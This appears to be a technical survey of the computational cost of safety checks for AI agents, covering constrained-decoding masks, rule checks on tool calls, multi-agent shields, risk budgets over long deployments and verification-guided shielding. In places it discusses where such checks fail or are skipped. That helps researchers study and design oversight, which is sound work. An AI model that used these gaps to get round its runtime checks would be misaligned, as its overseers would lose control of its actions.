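| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 2.3 ms | 0.15 ms |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 5.4 ms | 0.26 ms |
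| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10.4 ms | 0.52 ms |

With one request at a time, a mask that takes 0.13 milliseconds has an overhead ratio of about 1% for the largest of these models and 8% for the smallest. With 128 requests, the smallest model takes 0.11 milliseconds per token, so computing the masks one after another would take longer than running the model. XGrammar-2 avoids most of this delay by computing masks while the model runs. In end-to-end tests, its results were within 6% of those without a constraint.

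### Preparing a grammar that changes

Stack classification needs little time per token because it does a lot of work before decoding (generating text) begins. The table gives its figures for Llama 3. The last column shows how much decoding the 1-billion-parameter model must do before the time saved relative to llguidance makes up for the preparation.

| Grammar | Preparation | Memory during preparation | Memory in use | Decoding time to break even |
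|---|---|---|---|---|
| One JSON format | 28 s | 3 GiB | 2 MiB | 25 s |
| Java | 8 min | 41 GiB | 390 MiB | 2.4 min |
| SQL | 78 min | 255 GiB | 6.2 GiB | 47 min |

A provider can prepare the Java grammar once for each vocabulary and share the result. Preparing for agents that call tools is harder because each request may offer different tools, and each tool has its own input format. Linzhang Li and colleagues simulated this by drawing tools at random from a pool of 1,908. No request could reuse a complete grammar from an earlier one, but with 500 tools per request, 96% of the grammars' parts had already occurred in earlier requests.

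XGrammar-2 therefore stores masks for parts of grammars and computes many other masks only when the model reaches them. The table shows the effect of adding each technique in turn.

| Version | Preparation | Time per mask |
|---|---|---|
| Everything computed in advance | 4,960 ms | 0.05 ms |
| Masks computed when needed | 612 ms | 0.72 ms |
| Parts also shared between grammars | 535 ms | 0.33 ms |
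| Repeated structures also compressed | 5 ms | 0.13 ms |

The last version takes almost five seconds less to prepare than the first, but 0.08 milliseconds more per token. At these averages, computing everything in advance is faster overall only if the same grammar is used for more than about 61,000 tokens.

*From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) considers what happens when new rules arrive after the model has started writing. It notes that existing engines save computation when the grammar is fixed or already available.

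### Valid answers with distorted odds

Masking one token at a time can greatly change how often the model gives each valid answer. Suppose an agent must choose between two airports, London City and Paris Orly. Without a mask, the model starts with "London" 90% of the time, then continues with "Heathrow" in 99% of those cases and "City" in 1%. It starts with "Paris" 10% of the time and continues with "Orly" in 90% of those cases. It therefore writes "Paris Orly" in 9% of its answers and "London City" in 0.9%, so Paris Orly is ten times as likely. With the mask, "London" can only be followed by "City" and "Paris" only by "Orly", so the model writes "London City" 90% of the time and "Paris Orly" 10%.

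Masking reverses the order. Both "London" and "Paris" can begin a valid answer, so the mask does not affect the first choice, and 90% of answers still start with "London". The mask then removes "Heathrow", which leaves only "City", so London City makes up 90% of the answers. Without a mask, it would make up only 9% of the model's valid answers.

An exact correction would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the unmasked model would then complete a valid answer. That gives 0.9 × 0.01 for "London" and 0.1 × 0.9 for "Paris". However, the number of continuations to consider grows exponentially with the length of the text. The developer could instead let the model write whole answers without a mask and discard the invalid ones. This takes about ten attempts in the airport example. If each of 100 tokens had an independent 5% chance of breaking the grammar, it would take about 170.

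Masking can still make answers more accurate when the benefit of a valid format exceeds any harm from distorted odds. Yongmin Li and colleagues asked small models to produce JSON in a given format. Masking for that format raised the share of correct first attempts from 28% to 57% for a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters, and from 65% to 68% for a Qwen2.5 model with 500 million.

### Rule checks on tool calls

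A tool call may contain any program or message that the agent can write, so no mask could list every complete call. *AgentSpec* (2025) instead checks each call when the agent proposes it. Each rule has a triggering event, conditions to test and a response. For example, when a household robot is about to pour a liquid, a rule tests whether the target is allowed to get wet and stops the robot if it isn't. Rules triggered by other events add no tests to this action.

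Testing the conditions took 2.83 milliseconds on average for an agent that writes code and 1.11 milliseconds for a household agent. Whole runs took 25.4 and 9.82 seconds, respectively, so one evaluation takes about 0.01% of a run's time, and a hundred would add about 1%. These figures cover conditions that an ordinary program evaluates. A response that requires a decision from a person or a language model can take much longer.

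The speed of these checks does not show how well the rules cover the risks. With hand-written rules, the household agent did none of the hazardous tasks in the test, while its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Rules written by a language model stopped 87% of the risky programs. Some of the failures involved sensitive files that were not in the examples given to the model. The conditions also do not account for later steps, so they can miss dead ends like the van's island bridge.

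### One shield for a team or several

If each of *n* agents has *A* actions, the team has *A*ⁿ joint actions. Rules often have to apply to the joint action, because whether one robot may enter a cell depends on where the others are going. The number of joint states also grows exponentially with *n*. For example, four robots on a map of 100 cells have up to 100 million arrangements.

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues first built one central shield for the whole team. If a joint action is unsafe, the shield changes the actions of as few agents as possible. On grid maps where each robot had five actions, they could not build such a shield for more than two robots.

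They then divided the map into blocks and gave each block its own shield, a method they call factored shielding. The size of each shield depends on how many agents its block may hold, not on the size of the team, so the method saves less if many agents can gather in one block. With these shields, four agents had no collisions in 20,000 training episodes on each of two navigation tasks, compared with about 200 and 14,400 collisions without shields. Every shield took less than two minutes to build.

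Factored shields can also cause delays at the borders between blocks. A robot may cross only if the shields on both sides allow it, and another robot may not take its place until the first has left. The shields block two robots from crossing a border in step, even though this could be safe. On four maps with two robots, routes were 4% to 17% longer than with a central shield.

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, give each agent its own shield, and the agents do not need to communicate while acting. Their main example is a line of cars that can brake, accelerate or keep their speed. Each car observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them. A car cannot stop the one behind from hitting it, so its shield alone cannot guarantee safety. The designer therefore starts with the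 rear car, whose shield guarantees that it will never hit the car in front. The next car's shield relies on that guarantee and adds one for the car ahead of it, and so on up the line.

Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a central shield for three cars, two of which had shields, but the program had completed less than 3% of it after 12 hours. When they reduced the largest permitted gap between cars from 200 to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. At 200 metres, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and because the cars are alike, nine cars in a line of ten could use copies of it. Those nine cars have 19,683 joint actions, but their separate shields have only 27 individual actions to check.

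The designer has to choose the guarantees by hand, and each agent may rely only on agents earlier in the order. This ordering suits a line of cars, but not a team whose members all depend on one another.

### Safe joint actions that separate shields forbid

Suppose two robots stand at opposite ends of a bridge that can carry only one. Each can wait or cross, and of the four joint actions, only both crossing is unsafe. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses an equivalent example. If each robot's action must be safe whatever the other does, neither may cross, and the only joint action left is for both to wait.

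Suppose two robots can each wait or cross, but must not cross at the same time. Three joint actions are safe: both robots wait, or either one crosses while the other waits. Separate masks for each robot cannot keep all three, because masks that let either robot cross also let both cross at once. If one robot's mask makes it wait, the other may cross, which keeps two of the three. With ten robots and the same rule, eleven joint actions are safe, but separate masks can keep at most two of them at any one step.

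In three of the six environments that Adalat and colleagues tested, no set of ordinary separate shields could enforce the chosen rule. In one of these, two robots hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through. The rule is that the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. The runner's shield cannot assume that the others will stay on their plates, so it must keep the runner away from the doors. Adalat and colleagues solve this with contracts, which are sets of guarantees that a program checks together before training. In this example, the contract guarantees that the other two robots will stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal.

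In the largest environments, the program checked up to 12,001 possible contracts and approved up to 390. Each check covers the environment's states combined with a separate automaton for each agent's promise, so the computation done beforehand can still grow exponentially with the number of agents. According to Adalat and colleagues, a 2022 method by Melcer and co-authors also starts with a central shield and then splits it into separate ones. Both methods let the agents act without a central controller, but both require a joint computation first.

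Shields that rely on promises protect the team only if every agent keeps its promise. In the line of cars, a car without a working shield could hit the one in front, whose shield was designed on the assumption that the car behind would not hit it. *VACS* (2026) uses promise-based shields for agents that reason and exchange messages. Its guarantee holds only if the agents act in synchronised rounds and their messages meet agreed conditions.

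## Long deployments and checks that can be skipped

If a check takes the same time at every decision, total checking time grows in proportion to *T*, the number of decisions over the whole deployment. A one-millisecond check adds up to 17 minutes over a million decisions and almost 12 days over a billion. Work done in advance pays for itself once

$$T > \frac{C_{\text{advance}}}{\text{time saved per decision}}$$

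If two hours of preparation save two milliseconds per decision, the time saved equals the preparation time after 3.6 million decisions. A robot that acts ten times a second makes that many decisions in just over four days.

So far, each decision has required the same amount of computation. But a longer deployment can slow each check if the constraint allows some risk, and can require the designer to repeat the preparation if conditions change.

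### Dividing a fixed risk among more decisions

Suppose an agent may have at most a 1% chance of breaking a rule at any point in its deployment. If each decision carries an independent risk *p*, then

$$P(\text{at least one breach}) = 1-(1-p)^T \le pT$$

A risk of 0.01/*T* per decision therefore keeps the total risk over *T* decisions within 1%. For a million decisions, that is a risk of about one in a hundred million per decision.

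*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) builds this division into a shield. At each step, the shield permits an action only if a cautious backup policy could take over afterwards with a risk of failure below that step's allowance. The allowances add up to no more than the total limit. They can be equal if the task has a known length, but if it has no fixed end, they must shrink fast enough for their infinite sum to stay within the limit. For example, they can be proportional to 1/*t*² at step *t*, but the millionth decision then has an allowance of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵, less than a millionth of an equal share.

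Such small risks are hard to confirm by simulation. If *N* runs produce no failure, a designer can be 95% confident that the risk is below *p* when

$$(1-p)^N \le 0.05, \quad\text{or}\quad N \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Confirming a risk of one in a hundred million takes 300 million failure-free runs for a single decision. An agent that repeated the test at each of *T* decisions would need about 300*T* runs each time and 300*T*² in total, so doubling the length of the deployment would quadruple the total number of runs. Keeping the chance of any wrong approval below 5% over all million tests would take about 1.7 billion runs per decision.

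Ordinary testing can miss failures that matter over a long deployment. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) tested five navigation agents in 100 random trials and recorded no collisions. A hundred trials without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 3%. In further runs, the same agents collided at rates of 0.21% to 0.62%, and a formal analysis found inputs on which each agent would act unsafely.

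### Sampling with a learned model

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate risk with a neural network that has learned to predict how the environment responds. At each decision, the program simulates the proposed action many times, continues each simulation with the agent's own policy, and hands control to a backup policy if too many simulations end in a breach. With a perfect model, the estimate is within ε of the true risk with confidence 1 − δ if the number of simulations is at least

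$$N \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

A learned model needs four times as many. The table compares this bound with the failure-free test for a perfect model at 95% confidence, with ε set to the risk allowed per decision.

| Decisions sharing a 1% risk | Risk per decision | Failure-free runs | Simulations by the 2023 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² | 300 | 18,000 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 180 million |
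| 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 1.8 trillion |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ |

The bound grows faster because it has to hold for any level of risk, including 50%, where chance variation is largest. A designer who only wants to confirm that a risk is tiny can use the failure-free test.

In experiments with five Atari games, Goodall and Belardinelli tolerated a 10% risk over the next 30 steps, set ε to 0.09 and ran 512 simulations per decision. The bound for learned models gives a confidence of only about 75% with these settings. The shield reduced violations in every game, in one case from 427,476 to 10,936, but each game still had more than 10,000 violations over ten million training steps.

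The learned model's next-state probabilities must also be accurate to within ε/*k*, where *k* is the number of look-ahead steps. With four actions, each with four possible outcomes, the 2023 formula for estimating probabilities by counting requires about 11 million tries of each action in each state at the Atari settings, and about 10²¹ when ε is 10⁻⁸. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) extends the bounds to continuous states and actions. The number of simulations stays the same, but the condition on the model's accuracy is stricter.

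### Exact calculation and zero risk

A designer who knows the transition probabilities can calculate a risk of 10⁻⁸ without waiting for rare failures to appear in a sample. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) uses value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's risk from the risks of the states that can follow it. Ordinary value iteration approaches the true risk from below, so it may underestimate the risk when it stops. The paper therefore uses variants that provide an upper bound.

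The agent then carries its remaining risk allowance in its state and divides it among the possible next states, much as McMahan's 2025 method does with a limit on an average. No state may receive less than its calculated minimum risk. A decision that carries no risk uses none of the allowance, whereas dividing the allowance equally would waste that decision's share. The method is consistent with the impossibility result for shields that allow some risk, because here the agent declares in advance how it will divide the risk between paths.

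Tracking risk can become slower during a long run. Heck and colleagues give a time bound for one check by their optimistic shield that grows with the number of decisions already made, so total checking time would grow with *T*² over an unbroken run of *T* decisions. A program can avoid this by storing the running total and adding to it at each step.

When the allowed risk is zero, there is no risk to divide among decisions, so a classical shield can use the same table for every decision, however long the deployment, as long as its model still covers everything that can happen.

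### Rebuilding the shield

A model that covers a van's first week may not cover its first year, because a bridge could close or the brakes could wear. Rules can also change, as they do for the robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. If the designer has to rebuild the shield every *D* decisions, each rebuild's computation time is spread over only those *D* decisions, however long the deployment lasts. For example, a two-hour rebuild every 100,000 decisions adds an average of 72 milliseconds per decision.

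Rebuilding the shield also disrupts the agent. Brorholt and colleagues found that in three of their five environments, rewards fell after the first update and recovered as the agent adapted. They also found that a shield built from little data cannot distinguish a risky action from an unfamiliar one, and may block the actions that would provide the missing data. They therefore let the agent pick a random action at 5% of steps, even if the shield would block it. This improves the model but gives up the hard guarantee.

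Guarantees for shields built from data are also difficult to renew. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) proves that its estimate of the safe states is reliable with a chosen confidence, but the proof applies to a set fixed beforehand and requires independent data for each stage of the calculation. The paper acknowledges that the proof does not cover a program that repeatedly updates its shield from one growing dataset. Even with fresh data, the risk of error can accumulate over repeated rebuilds. If each of 100 rebuilds has an independent 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all are correct is about 37%.

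### Removing the shield after training

An agent that had learned to obey the constraints on its own would not need checks at every decision. The researchers who timed online shielding in Snake tested whether training with a shield produces such an agent. They trained one kind of agent to concentrate on eating apples and another to take risks by cutting off its opponent. Some agents trained without a shield, some with an ordinary shield, and some with a shield that also penalized each blocked action by 100 points. Every 10,000 training steps, the researchers ran the current policy without a shield for 1,000 games.

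The shielded agents earned more during training, but in most experiments they had more collisions than the unshielded agents once the shield was removed. An agent with an ordinary shield never experiences the consequences of a blocked action, so the action may look harmless to it. Combining penalties with a strict shield made the apple-eating agent much safer, though still less safe than the one trained without a shield, and helped the risk-taking agent less. The researchers suggest that agents learn less easily from a penalty for an action that might lead to a collision several moves later than from a collision itself. With a strict shield restored, no agent lost a game through a collision.

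Other methods train agents to need fewer interventions. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) describe agents that repeatedly head for a goal through an unsafe area while the shield repeatedly brakes. They penalize expected future violations when updating the policy. On one navigation task, three versions of this method had 9,400 to 13,900 violations over a million steps, compared with 25,000 for an agent trained with a Lagrangian penalty and no shield. The shield stayed active throughout, so these results do not show how the agents would behave without it. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) describes REVEL, which uses the shield's interventions as feedback to improve the policy through imitation.

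A shield must check an action before approving it, so intervening less often does not reduce the number of checks. In tests by Corsi, Amir and colleagues, a standard shield ran at every decision but changed only 5% to 11% of actions.

### Proving where the shield is unnecessary

Verification-guided shielding, the method that Corsi, Amir and colleagues propose, omits the check where a proof shows that the policy is already safe. It works as follows:

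1. A program divides the space of possible inputs into regions and uses sampling to find those where the policy appears safe.
2. A verifier tries to prove that the policy acts safely on every input in each of these regions. If it finds a counterexample, it marks the region as unsafe.
3. Another program merges neighbouring unsafe regions, which makes them quicker to search. Some safe inputs may end up in the merged regions, but this only causes unnecessary checks.
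4. During deployment, the agent looks up the region of its current input and calls the shield only if the region has no proof.

The table gives running times for five agents on each of two navigation tasks, as multiples of the time without a shield.

| Task | Shield at every decision | Shield only in unproved regions | Share of decisions that call the shield | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31–40× | 13–21.5× | 29–45% | 41–65% |
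| Mapless Navigation | 4.4–4.8× | 1.5–3.6× | 1–62% | 20–71% |

Skipping checks saves substantial time but leaves some overhead. One Mapless Navigation agent called the shield at only 2.1% of decisions and still took 1.8 times as long as without one, probably because it had to look up the region every time. The slowest decisions take at least as long as when the shield runs every time, because they need both the look-up and the shield. As with filters that reuse their previous solution, the average time improves more than the worst case.

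Verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per agent in Particle World. Corsi, Amir and colleagues skipped this step in Mapless Navigation to save time, so the guarantee there is only statistical. The proofs also apply to only one policy, so if the agent keeps learning, the designer has to repeat the verification after each change, whereas an ordinary shield works with any policy.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) applies the idea to robots controlled by large neural networks, which are too big for current verifiers. It splits the controller into a large network and a small one. The large network interprets images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers to the small network, which also receives readings from safety sensors and chooses the action. The verifier analyses only the small network, for every list of numbers that the large one could send.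 A designer could therefore retrain the large network without repeating the verification, as long as the small one stays the same.

The verifier certified 79% to 99% of the small network's possible inputs, in 23 seconds to 55 minutes. In simulation, the shield changed 0.09% to 1.13% of actions, and there were no violations. The success rate fell by about two percentage points or less in three of the four setups, but from 80% to 68% in the fourth.

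On a physical robot, the shield ran at 7.8% of steps. The robot had no collisions in 18 trials with the shield, but collided in 28% of trials without it. Eighteen trials without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 15%. The success rate was 61% with or without the shield. Because the rules concern distances measured by a laser sensor, the researchers did not have to repeat the verification when they moved from simulation to the real room.

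The certificates in the 2026 paper are also statistical. They give 99.99% confidence that the small network acts unsafely on at most 0.5% of the certified region. If the robot encountered all certified inputs equally often, this could still allow 5,000 unsafe actions in a million decisions there, so a long deployment under a hard constraint needs the full proof.

### When choosing an action takes longer

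A check that takes a fixed amount of time adds proportionally less overhead when the policy takes longer to run. In Particle World, the standard shield has an overhead ratio of 30 to 39. If the policy took 1,000 times as long to run, the same shield would have a ratio of 0.03 to 0.04.

A check that runs the policy itself does not get this benefit. The Atari shield simulates 512 futures of 15 steps, so it calls the policy more than 7,000 times for each real decision. If each call takes ten times as long, that part of the check also takes ten times as long. Running the simulations in parallel reduces the delay but not the total computation. The shield in the 2026 paper by Goodall and Belardinelli evaluates what the backup policy would do after the proposed action, so its checking time need not rise with the size of the main policy.

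The table shows what happens to the overhead ratio if choosing an action takes ten times as long as before.

| Check | Checking time | Overhead ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Table look-up, or a quadratic program of fixed size | unchanged | 0.1× |
| Simulated backup plan, twice as long as before | 2× | 0.2× |
| Tree search with eight branches per step, one step deeper | 8× | 0.8× |
| The same search, two steps deeper | 64× | 6.4× |
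| Simulation dominated by calls to the agent's own policy | 10× | 1× |

The search depth needed depends on how far ahead the dead ends lie, so a larger policy does not by itself require a deeper search. An agent that spends more computation on the same short task can keep the same check. But if people give the agent longer tasks because it is more capable, an early choice may have consequences hundreds of steps later, and a tree search deep enough to find them could grow much faster than the policy.
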